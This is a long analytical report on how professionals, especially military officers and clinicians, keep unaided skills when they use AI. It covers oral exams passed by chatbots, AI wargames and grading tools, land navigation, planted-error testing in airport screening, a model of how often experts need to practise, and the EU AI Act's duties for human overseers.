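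Woessner proposes that instructors have students critique AI's arguments whenever they use it in class, and praise those who find flaws. Students would also give moral dilemmas to several AI systems and compare the answers to see how programmers' choices shape them. Throughout the year, they would face checkpoints without AI, such as handwritten exams, multiple-choice tests and discussions, and knowing these were coming would give them a reason to do the reading. When he taught statistics, Woessner made students work out regressions with a simple calculator before they relied on software.

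Woessner (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education*, replied that faculty must make sure AI does not replace students' progress in reading, writing and critical thinking. RealClearEducation's *The Limits of A.I. in Military Education* (2026) summarises the reply as a warning against choosing between a ban and permissive rules. Lacey calls this "middle way" a disguised excuse for the status quo and describes it as keeping AI from students until they have mastered the basics. Woessner explicitly rejects a ban, but he invites Lacey's reading when he compares his plan to teaching children arithmetic before they use calculators. Lacey has not changed his position. Small Wars Journal's *JSOU’s SOF Professional Podcast* (2026) announced a March episode in which he argued that resisting AI in the classroom was no longer viable.

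Evidence from other fields favors Woessner's case for testing officers without AI, but Lacey is probably right that colleges can't stop officers from using it the rest of the time.

### Cheating and oral exams

In *Change or Just Cheating?*, published in January 2026, an Army instructor and a recent graduate of an Army course report that AI cheating is becoming pervasive in military colleges (Devine and Graham, 2026). Several students told them that they had used AI to write papers or answer exam questions, and some admitted spending more time deceiving AI detectors than composing their own thoughts. Devine and Graham accept that hard evidence is limited because such cheating is difficult to prove. If they are right about how widely it is spreading, a written grade no longer shows whether an officer can reason without AI.

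They fault Lacey for playing down the misconduct and Woessner for treating AI mainly as a problem of measurement. They would build the curriculum around working with AI but also have officers practise without it, since an enemy could cut off access when officers need it most. They would also assign less reading, because heavy workloads encourage cheating. Some assessments would be "AI-proof", such as having officers analyse a crisis as it unfolds and present their findings in a live discussion. The discussion is important because a chatbot with web access can analyse today's news.

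Lacey and Woessner both rely on talking to students to find out what they know. In the Army War College's oral exam, examiners choose three questions from a list of 12 that students have seen beforehand. For each one, the student speaks for about five minutes and then answers follow-up questions for ten. Students could memorise AI-written answers to the 12 questions, so the exam depends heavily on the follow-up questions, which they can't know in advance.

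In the 2026 experiment, panels gave this exam to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok by voice. All four passed, with average grades from B+ to A. Only eight examiners took part, and all knew they were grading AI. The exam is still useful because students take it in person without a chatbot, but the result shows that it largely tests command of strategic concepts, which AI can now supply. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* recommends that colleges concentrate on judgment instead.

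The examiners caught the models' mistakes because they knew the material, which shows why officers still need that knowledge. ChatGPT described an outdated process for deciding what equipment the forces need as if it were current, and made up a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini confused the Army's operating concept with the one for all the services.

### The staff college's AI wargame

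Military colleges have tried several uses of AI, but most of the published results are practitioners' reports without control groups. They show what the colleges are doing but provide little evidence on whether officers learn more.

*US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes a one-day wargame at Fort Leavenworth in which AI worked out the results of students' plans. Students and instructors had built the software in a little over a week. The 32 players first received two hours of instruction on using AI, writing prompts and overriding its output. In each turn, which took about 20 minutes, they entered their plan, reviewed about a page and a half of results and entered clarifications. They completed nine turns in the day, compared with the usual two or so in a wargame with dice.

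More turns give officers more chances to see a plan fail and try another, which could help them if the results are realistic. But if the AI wrongly predicts how a battle would go, officers could be mis-skilled, learning the wrong lesson nine times instead of twice. Hauck reports that the AI uncovered blind spots in students' plans, but doesn't say how often it was wrong or whether students noticed its errors.

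AI can also leave out something important. In another exercise, at the Army War College, an AI system failed to point planners towards Taiwan, a critical factor, because its scenario data didn't cover it. Planners would have to think of Taiwan themselves, much as a radiologist has to find a cancer that the software hasn't marked.

The AI also does calculations and analysis that a staff would need hours to do by hand. Some of this work is drudgery, but some of it may teach officers how supply, distance and time limit a plan. The college could test this by giving the same planning problem, without AI, to groups that had played each version.

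### Grading essays as practice for overruling AI

The same college tested an AI grading assistant called Athena. Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Joyce, who heads digital education there, reports the results in *AI-First Professional Military Education* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Athena graded 50 exams that faculty had already marked, without seeing the faculty grades. It came within five percentage points of the faculty grade on 84% of the exams, and the average difference was 2.6 points.

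Exam grades often fall in a narrow range, and if these did, a program that gave every student the class average might also have come close. Joyce doesn't report how closely two instructors agreed, which would be the natural comparison. The grades differed by more than five points on about eight of the 50 exams, and for those an instructor would need to decide whether Athena or the original grader had made the mistake.

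Joyce's team then had Athena imitate 50 graders with different habits, such as being strict, being lenient or caring most about doctrine. They ran all 50 on two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, making 100 simulated graders. The models produced "subtle but significant differences", although Joyce gives no figures. Joyce argues that instructors who see such disagreement learn to ask what caused it, and that commanders need the same habit when AI recommends a target.

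Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from 100 independent graders, because fifty versions of one model are likely to share its blind spots. Some of the spread also arises because the team told some graders to be strict and others to be lenient.

Grading gives instructors plenty of practice at questioning AI, and their mistakes do little harm. But an instructor can spend an hour rereading an essay, while the Patriot crews in Iraq had only moments to question their system's output. Grades are also partly a matter of opinion, so instructors may never learn whether they were right to override Athena. Training with recorded radar tracks of known aircraft would give operators clearer feedback.

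Athena did help faculty by finding contradictory directions in some exam questions and grading guides. Students had already complained that these were confusing, and faculty revised them for the following year. The college also uses an AI agent called Socrates to question students about course material in writing. Joyce suggests grading students' conversations with AI as well as their finished papers, much as Lacey plans to grade prompts. This would show how well a student questions an AI's answers, but not what the student could do without AI.

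### The Sergeants Major Academy

Jesus Gonzalez, an instructor who trains the Army's most senior enlisted soldiers, describes a different problem in *Observations From Behind the Desk of An Instructor* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Students who are good with AI can produce a polished 2,000-word paper in minutes, while classmates who don't use it may need days. Instructors noticed that some students' papers didn't match the way they spoke or wrote informally. Faculty in some courses responded with more oral exams, presentations and graded discussions.

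Gonzalez regards this as a stopgap. He wants some assignments that allow AI and are graded on how well students evaluate and improve its output, and others that students do without it. The academy would also have to train its instructors, since some are uncomfortable with AI. His account is based on his observations as a practitioner, not a formal study, but the mismatch he describes resembles what Ke and colleagues, writing about medicine, call false proficiency.

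In *AI in Military Education*, Augier and Porchia borrow the terms never-skilling, mis-skilling and deskilling from medicine to describe the risks to officers. They are particularly concerned that officers who hand analysis and planning to AI will get less experience with ambiguous problems. They propose building AI into lessons in ways that keep students thinking.

In *Educating the AI-Ready Warfighter*, Smith (2025) suggests one such exercise, in which students compare an AI's answers with their own, preferably writing theirs first. Smith, then an officer at the Air War College, thought blanket bans on AI in written assignments were unenforceable and wanted students to document how they had used it.

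### What defence policy requires

US policy pushes colleges towards Lacey's position. Joyce quotes the Defense Department's AI strategy, which calls for an "AI-first" force and for experiments with AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to striking targets. The Army's Combined Arms Center, which oversees much of the Army's education, has a revised policy that lets students use AI tools, according to its then commander in *Faster Wars, Smarter Minds* (Beagle, 2025).

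Beagle also reports one of the few measurements of what such training achieves. A group of sergeants and other noncommissioned officers scored 62% on a test of data knowledge before training and 92% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and the test didn't measure whether the officers would catch an AI's mistake.

Lacey cites the AI Action Plan, in which the White House tells the government to turn "Senior Military Colleges" into hubs of AI research and teaching. He reads this as a plan for the war colleges. In US law, however, the term refers to a few colleges, such as Norwich University and The Citadel, that train cadets while they study for undergraduate degrees. If the plan uses the term in that sense, it concerns students of about 20, who have much less experience to fall back on than the officers Lacey discusses.

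The rules on weapons cover operators' competence in more detail. The Pentagon last rewrote Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2023. The directive requires the services to train operators and commanders to understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. This addresses one weakness in the Patriot crews' training. But the directive covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to a staff officer who drafts a plan with a chatbot. It also lets the services decide the content and amount of training.

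Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted ethical principles for AI in 2022. One requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI-enabled systems and their outputs. Like the American directive, it requires understanding but does not set a level of performance without AI that people must maintain.

### Maps, compasses and stars

Armed forces have been more specific about navigation, where they fear losing satellite positioning (GPS) rather than AI. In spring 2022, the US Army tried putting land navigation back into its Basic Leader Course, which prepares soldiers for their first leadership roles. Half of the roughly 900 soldiers in the trial failed, according to *Army Basic Leader Course Will Soon Be Longer* (2023). Michael Weimer, the Army's most senior enlisted soldier, concluded that units either weren't practising or weren't practising to the standard. He said soldiers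 in Iraq and Afghanistan had repeatedly driven the same routes with GPS.

The Army has restored traditional land navigation to its Basic Leader Course. *Traditional Land Navigation Returns to the Basic Leader Course* (Trujillo, 2024) describes the first class to complete the traditional course without GPS, at Fort Bliss, Texas, in August 2024. Over two days, soldiers learned map reading in a classroom and then found their way by map and compass, first in the dark from 3 a.m. and later in daylight. The stated reason was that enemy interference and technical faults are likely to make electronic devices unreliable in a major war.

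The instructors saw that some soldiers had forgotten how to plot a point on a map (deskilling) and others had never known (never-skilling). After the training, 98% of the class passed, which suggests that a short course can teach the basics. The figure isn't comparable with the 50% who failed in 2022, because the Fort Bliss soldiers navigated in teams for safety, so a soldier who couldn't plot a point could follow a teammate who could.

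Active-duty soldiers were already required to practise land navigation every year, but the skill evidently faded because nobody made sure that units met the requirement. The Army still considers the problem unsolved. *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, 2026) reported in December that the Army was putting renewed emphasis on basic skills because soldiers may lose both GPS and radio.

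The US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, after years without it, because the Navy wanted a backup in case an enemy jammed or hacked GPS. Navigators use a sextant to measure the angle of the sun or a star above the horizon, then work out the ship's position from the time and printed tables. The method works without any signal that an enemy can interfere with, but it requires a clear sky and regular practice.

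### Losing a system and doubting it

Most military arguments for keeping unaided skills are about losing access to a system. Amanda Collazzo, an Air Force major writing for the Modern War Institute, wants colleges to restrict AI so that leaders can still solve problems when an enemy cuts them off from it. Collazzo also mentions compromised AI, which calls for different training.

GPS illustrates the difference. Jamming blocks the signal, so the receiver shows no position and the soldier takes out a map. Spoofing sends a false signal, so the receiver shows the wrong position. A soldier who has practised with a map only when the receiver is off could walk confidently in the wrong direction. To catch the error, soldiers need the habit of checking the receiver against the hills and roads around them even when it seems to be working. Instructors could test this habit by giving some receivers a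 false position without warning.

*What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (Reid, 2026) comes closest to covering both problems. Reid wants commanders to draw a "competence line" between tasks they can leave to machines, tasks people and machines should share, and skills soldiers must be able to use unaided. Commanders should also identify where human judgment has to guard against flawed output, and train and assess soldiers accordingly. A staff could practise for an outage by planning an operation with its AI tools switched off. To practise questioning the tools' output, it could leave them on while an instructor changed an important detail, such as the capacity of a bridge on the supply route, to see whether anyone checked.

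## Proposals for required practice and testing without AI

An employer that wants its staff to keep their unaided skills has to decide when to take the AI away and whether to test people while it is still on. The table compares five ways of doing this. Aviation has long used periodic tests, and airport security has long used planted errors, but there is little evidence on how well any of the five methods works for people who use AI.

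| Design | Who proposes or uses it | What it mainly protects | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | *Flight rules for clinical AI* | Ability to carry on during an outage | Some patients lose the AI's help |
| Periodic unaided tests | Verdonk; airlines already use them | The same ability, by revealing decline | Time away from work |
| Proof of unaided skill before AI access | Ke and colleagues, for medical students | Learning the skill in the first place | Trainees wait for a useful tool |
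| Answering before seeing the AI's output | Wachter, for trainees making diagnoses | An independent answer to compare with the AI's | Extra time on every case |
| Planted errors during normal work | Airports, for luggage screeners | Noticing and rejecting wrong output | More false alarms, or a planted error that someone acts on |

### Taking the AI away

*Flight rules for clinical AI*, a proposal from eye doctors and aviation experts, suggests "manual proficiency quotas", a number of cases that each clinician would handle without AI. The hospital could use the results as a baseline to see whether the clinician or the AI was getting worse. Nobody knows how many unaided cases would be enough. For a similar reason, the FAA warns airlines against quotas of manual flying hours that lack scientific support.

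The doctors in the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies did about half their examinations with the AI software off, so they were in effect already doing scheduled work without AI. Their unaided detection rate fell in Poland and held steady in Japan. If AI did cause the fall in Poland, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

The proposal also recommends monitoring how often clinicians agree with the AI. This takes few resources, but the result is hard to interpret. Rising agreement could mean that clinicians have stopped thinking for themselves or that the AI has improved. A hospital can tell the difference only in cases where it later learns the right answer.

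Periodic tests avoid this problem if the examiner knows the answers in advance. The UK's diabetic eye screening programme regularly benchmarks the people who grade its retinal photographs, but most doctors face nothing similar after their specialty exams. Reusing old images costs little and puts no patient at risk. Neither this proposal nor Verdonk's call for thresholds of unaided proficiency specifies what should happen to a doctor who fails. Airlines don't let pilots who fail carry passengers, but a small hospital that did the same with its doctors might have to cancel clinics.

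Some professional bodies have chosen education instead. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026) sets out the position of the British Society of Echocardiography, which represents people who perform heart ultrasound. Patients told the society that staff should stay competent for when AI is inaccurate or unavailable. The society recognises deskilling as a risk, but its main remedy is teaching staff about data, AI models and quality assurance. This may help them question the AI, but it gives them no practice at measuring a heart without it.

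Medical educators' plans for phased training require trainees to show that they can do a task unaided before they use AI for it. The requirement is meant to prevent never-skilling, in which trainees who rely on AI never learn the skill. The trials in which learners did worse after practising with a chatbot support this reasoning, but none tested such a requirement. Doctors who pass can still lose the skill later, so they would also need periodic tests.

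### Answering first

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion protects a person's independent judgment while still letting them use the AI's help. Sánchez describes a doctor who forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. This is a conceptual ideal, not a description of observed doctors. The best evidence for answering first comes from Xu and colleagues' experiments, in which people did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they had seen its suggestion first.

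The design also lets a hospital measure unaided performance continuously, if the software records each first answer. These measurements may underestimate what doctors can do, because a doctor who knows that help is coming may try less hard.

Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's answer does not suit every task. Colonoscopy software marks growths on live video, so the doctor has no natural moment to answer first. A pilot can't pause an approach to write down a plan either, although a crew could agree on the expected speed and altitude before reading what the computer has calculated.

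### Fake threats in airport luggage

The idea of planting targets is older than airport security. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed earlier suggestions to use it with industrial inspectors and people monitoring radar.

Airports now use software called threat image projection. It adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the fake image. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

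Airports do this partly because people tend to miss things that rarely appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a laboratory luggage task in which people were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Errors by a good AI are also rare, so people may miss them for the same reason.

The largest body of data comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed almost 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. To check whether scores on fake threats reflected real skill, they used 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these. Each additional standard deviation in a screener's score on fake threats was associated with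 nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching the real item.

A fair score requires many fake threats. In the first two and a half years, about 100 per screener were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners rather than chance. Researchers recommend at least 80% before an employer orders someone to retrain. Reaching that level required between 159 and 324 fake threats per screener, depending on the period. By the last six months, more than four in five screeners had seen too few.

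More fake threats became necessary because average scores rose and most screeners scored near the top. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. Each of the airport's two collections contained about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10% a year. No group worked without fake threats, so the data can't show that they improved detection.

Screeners also did better on fake threats than on real ones. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 images from an airport's system. In about one in six, the fake item lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, screeners at that airport would have missed 12.8% of fake threats instead of 11.7%. The choice of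 bag mattered more, as the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left out images of simple bags and loose items, and a real smuggler would probably choose a cluttered bag.

### Whether planted targets improve detection

Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. Chen and Howe describe one in which people searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target. At intervals, the researchers added ten blocks of 40 bags, with a target in half the bags, and told people how they had done on those blocks. People then missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones. But they raised more false alarms and got no better at telling bags with a target from bags without one.

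*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the same researchers tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly, and that only the bursts of frequent targets helped. Later experiments with airport screeners and with specialists who look for cervical cancer cells were more encouraging, because bursts improved their ability to tell targets from harmless images. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners' improvement lasted when threats became rare again. Chen and Howe note that such effects fade within a few dozen images, so an employer would have to keep planting targets.

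Chen and Howe tested the use of planted tumours in breast screening. Volunteers aged 19 to 29, none of them radiologists, looked for simulated tumours, which appeared in 4% of ordinary images. Planting more raised the share to 44%. The researchers compared one reader who saw planted tumours with two readers who did not, keeping the workload equal. The planted tumours raised both hits and false alarms but did not clearly improve readers' ability to distinguish images with tumours from those without. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial, though their result doesn't rule out a benefit over a single reader without planted tumours.

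### What carries over to supervising AI

A hospital could adapt the airport method by occasionally showing a radiologist a wrong AI verdict on a scan, then revealing the error before anyone acts on it. Revealing it in time is essential because a planted diagnosis could lead to surgery if the software failed to withdraw it, whereas an airport can delete a fake bomb from the screen. Pilots and endoscopists act within seconds, so they should face planted errors only in a simulator.

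The planted errors also have to resemble ones the AI makes. The obvious source is its record of confirmed mistakes, with new ones added regularly so that staff don't learn to recognise them. Some of the planted errors need to be omissions, since breast-screening readers caught far fewer cancers when the software failed to mark them.

Individual scores would be hard to obtain in low-volume work. If 3% of cases contained a planted error, a doctor would have to see more than 3,000 cases to encounter 100 planted errors. An endoscopist who performed 300 examinations a year would need over a decade. In such jobs, planted errors can help keep people alert and measure a whole department's performance, but they can't be used to rank its members fairly.

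Airports usually can't calculate how often each screener raises a false alarm, because the system records only a total for rejected bags, many of which break rules on liquids or packing. An employer whose staff check an AI's work needs to know how often each person rejects correct outputs. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, it is right 19 times as often as it is wrong. Planted errors must therefore raise the share of the AI's mistakes that staff catch by 19 percentage points to offset each extra percentage point of correct outputs they reject. If planted errors only make staff more suspicious, accuracy could fall.

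Planted errors could also give people a false sense of security. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it hasn't added one. They recommend keeping covert tests as well. A hospital could also have an auditor insert an occasional error that the software doesn't identify as a test, provided the auditor steps in before it affects the patient.

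### How often an expert would need to practise

The override formula can turn assumptions about fading skill into a practice interval. Suppose the AI errs 5% of the time, and the expert wrongly overrides 2% of its right outputs but is always correct when overriding a wrong one. Wrongful overrides then introduce errors in 1.9% of all cases (2% of 95%). To make up for this, the expert must catch 38% of the AI's errors, since 38% of 5% is 1.9%.

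If the expert starts by catching 60% of errors, and this rate halves every 12 months without practice, the catch rate after *t* months is 60% × 2^(−*t*/12). It falls to 38% after 7.9 months. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Catch rate needed to break even | Months until the expert falls below it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 8 |
| Catch rate halves every 6.5 months | 38% | 4 |
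| Catch rate halves every 24 months | 38% | 16 |
| AI errs 10% of the time | 18% | 21 |
| AI errs 3% of the time | 65% | Below it from the start |
| Expert wrongly overrides 1% of right outputs | 19% | 20 |
| Expert wrongly overrides 3% of right outputs | 57% | Less than 1 |
| Missing an error does twice the harm of a wrongful override | 19% | 20 |

The rate of wrongful overrides affects the interval as much as the speed of forgetting does. Cutting that rate from 2% to 1% halves the catch rate the expert needs to break even, which lengthens the interval by 12 months. If wrongful overrides become more common as skill fades, the interval is shorter. It would be about five months if their rate doubled every two years. If the catch rate levelled off at 40% instead of continuing to fall, it would never drop to the break-even point.

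Eight months is also too long to wait between practice sessions, because more than half the benefit of letting the expert override the AI is gone after four months. The calculation assumes that practice restores the full 60%, which a short refresher may not do.

Researchers have measured some of these quantities in experiments, but not all of them for the same people in ordinary work. The dermatology physicians who used CORA rejected 67 of its right answers, so they would have had to correct 67 of its 92 errors (73%) to make up for that. They corrected only 31, so they needed better judgment before any practice schedule could help.

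Nobody has measured how quickly professionals who use AI lose the ability to catch its errors. The 6.5-month figure comes from the 2025 meta-analysis of skill decay and may not apply to diagnosis, or to experts who still see cases every day. The eight-month interval is therefore only an illustration. An employer could test the same staff every few months and replace it with an estimate based on the results.

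### Withholding a tool that helps patients

The most serious objection to scheduled work without AI is that some patients would receive worse care. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which detection software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a clinic with similar results switched the software off for 5% of its examinations, its doctors would find adenomas in about seven fewer patients in every 1,000. Many of the missed adenomas would be small, and the trial did not measure whether finding them prevented cancer.

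In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without it. Screening 5% of women without AI would therefore miss about seven more cancers for every 100,000 women screened. AI also cut the reading workload by 44%, so reading 5% of scans without it would add about 4% to radiologists' current workload.

Patients also suffer if doctors can't work during an outage or catch an error, as supporters can point out. But these trials measured the AI's benefit, while Sánchez concludes that nobody has established how large or lasting the loss of skill is. Where a tool clearly helps, hospitals should look first for practice that doesn't take it away from patients. Radiologists can read old scans, or read new ones alone before they see the AI's marks. An endoscopist could inspect a section of bowel unaided and then again with the software on, although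 this would prolong the procedure.

Switching AI off is easier to justify when its benefit is uncertain, especially in a trial that measures both the benefit and any loss of skill. Patients should know when AI is switched off. Bennett and colleagues think that clinicians need not tell each patient about AI used for routine measurements, but may need to explain AI that influences a diagnosis. By the same reasoning, a clinic may need to tell patients when it deliberately withholds AI that would influence a diagnosis.

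Airlines reduce the risk of practising without automation by having pilots fly by hand when the weather is good and the workload is low. Doctors could practise without AI on straightforward cases, but these may not prepare them for the difficult ones in which the AI fails. Simulated patients and past cases are a safer way to practise difficult cases.

### Rehearsed tests and limited time

Another objection is that people learn to pass the test. The FAA criticizes pilots' familiar exercises for this reason, and the rising scores on fake threats may be another example. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images once average scores approach 90%. Hospitals could do the same with old scans. *Flight rules for clinical AI* also suggests unannounced breaks from AI, which people can't prepare for. These are safest in a simulation, or with a supervisor who can turn the AI back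 on.

A test that people have rehearsed can still identify those who have lost basic skills, but it is much less useful for judging whether someone who passes would notice an unfamiliar error.

Time is a more practical constraint. According to the proposal, the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, or 16 hours a year. If a hospital gave each of its 100 specialists the same amount of practice, it would lose 1,600 hours of their work a year, roughly one full-time post, and would also have to pay for instructors and equipment. It could reduce the time needed by testing everyone briefly and training only those who need it, or by concentrating on emergencies that can't wait until the AI is working again. Where AI has saved as much time as it did in Swedish breast screening, practice would use only a small part of that time.

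### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone to show unaided skill, although it could have made some of this practice compulsory. It regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices. Its main rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand the systems' capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system.

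Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not define competence as the ability to do the task without the system, so a hospital could plausibly try to comply by giving overseers a course on the system's limits. The trial of AI-trained doctors suggests that awareness of automation bias is weak protection against it.

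These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of the duties were due to start.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties now apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
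| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duties apply to systems on the market before these dates only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older diagnostic tool without ever having to meet the Act's standard for overseers.

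The Act will have less direct effect on pilots and military officers. It excludes systems used only for military purposes. When EU rule-makers regulate AI safety components in civil aviation, they must take into account the Act's requirements for the systems themselves, including Article 14. This obligation does not cover the Act's separate duty to choose competent overseers, so aviation law still governs pilots' competence.

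A related duty already applies to all kinds of AI. Employers originally had to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support AI literacy and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".
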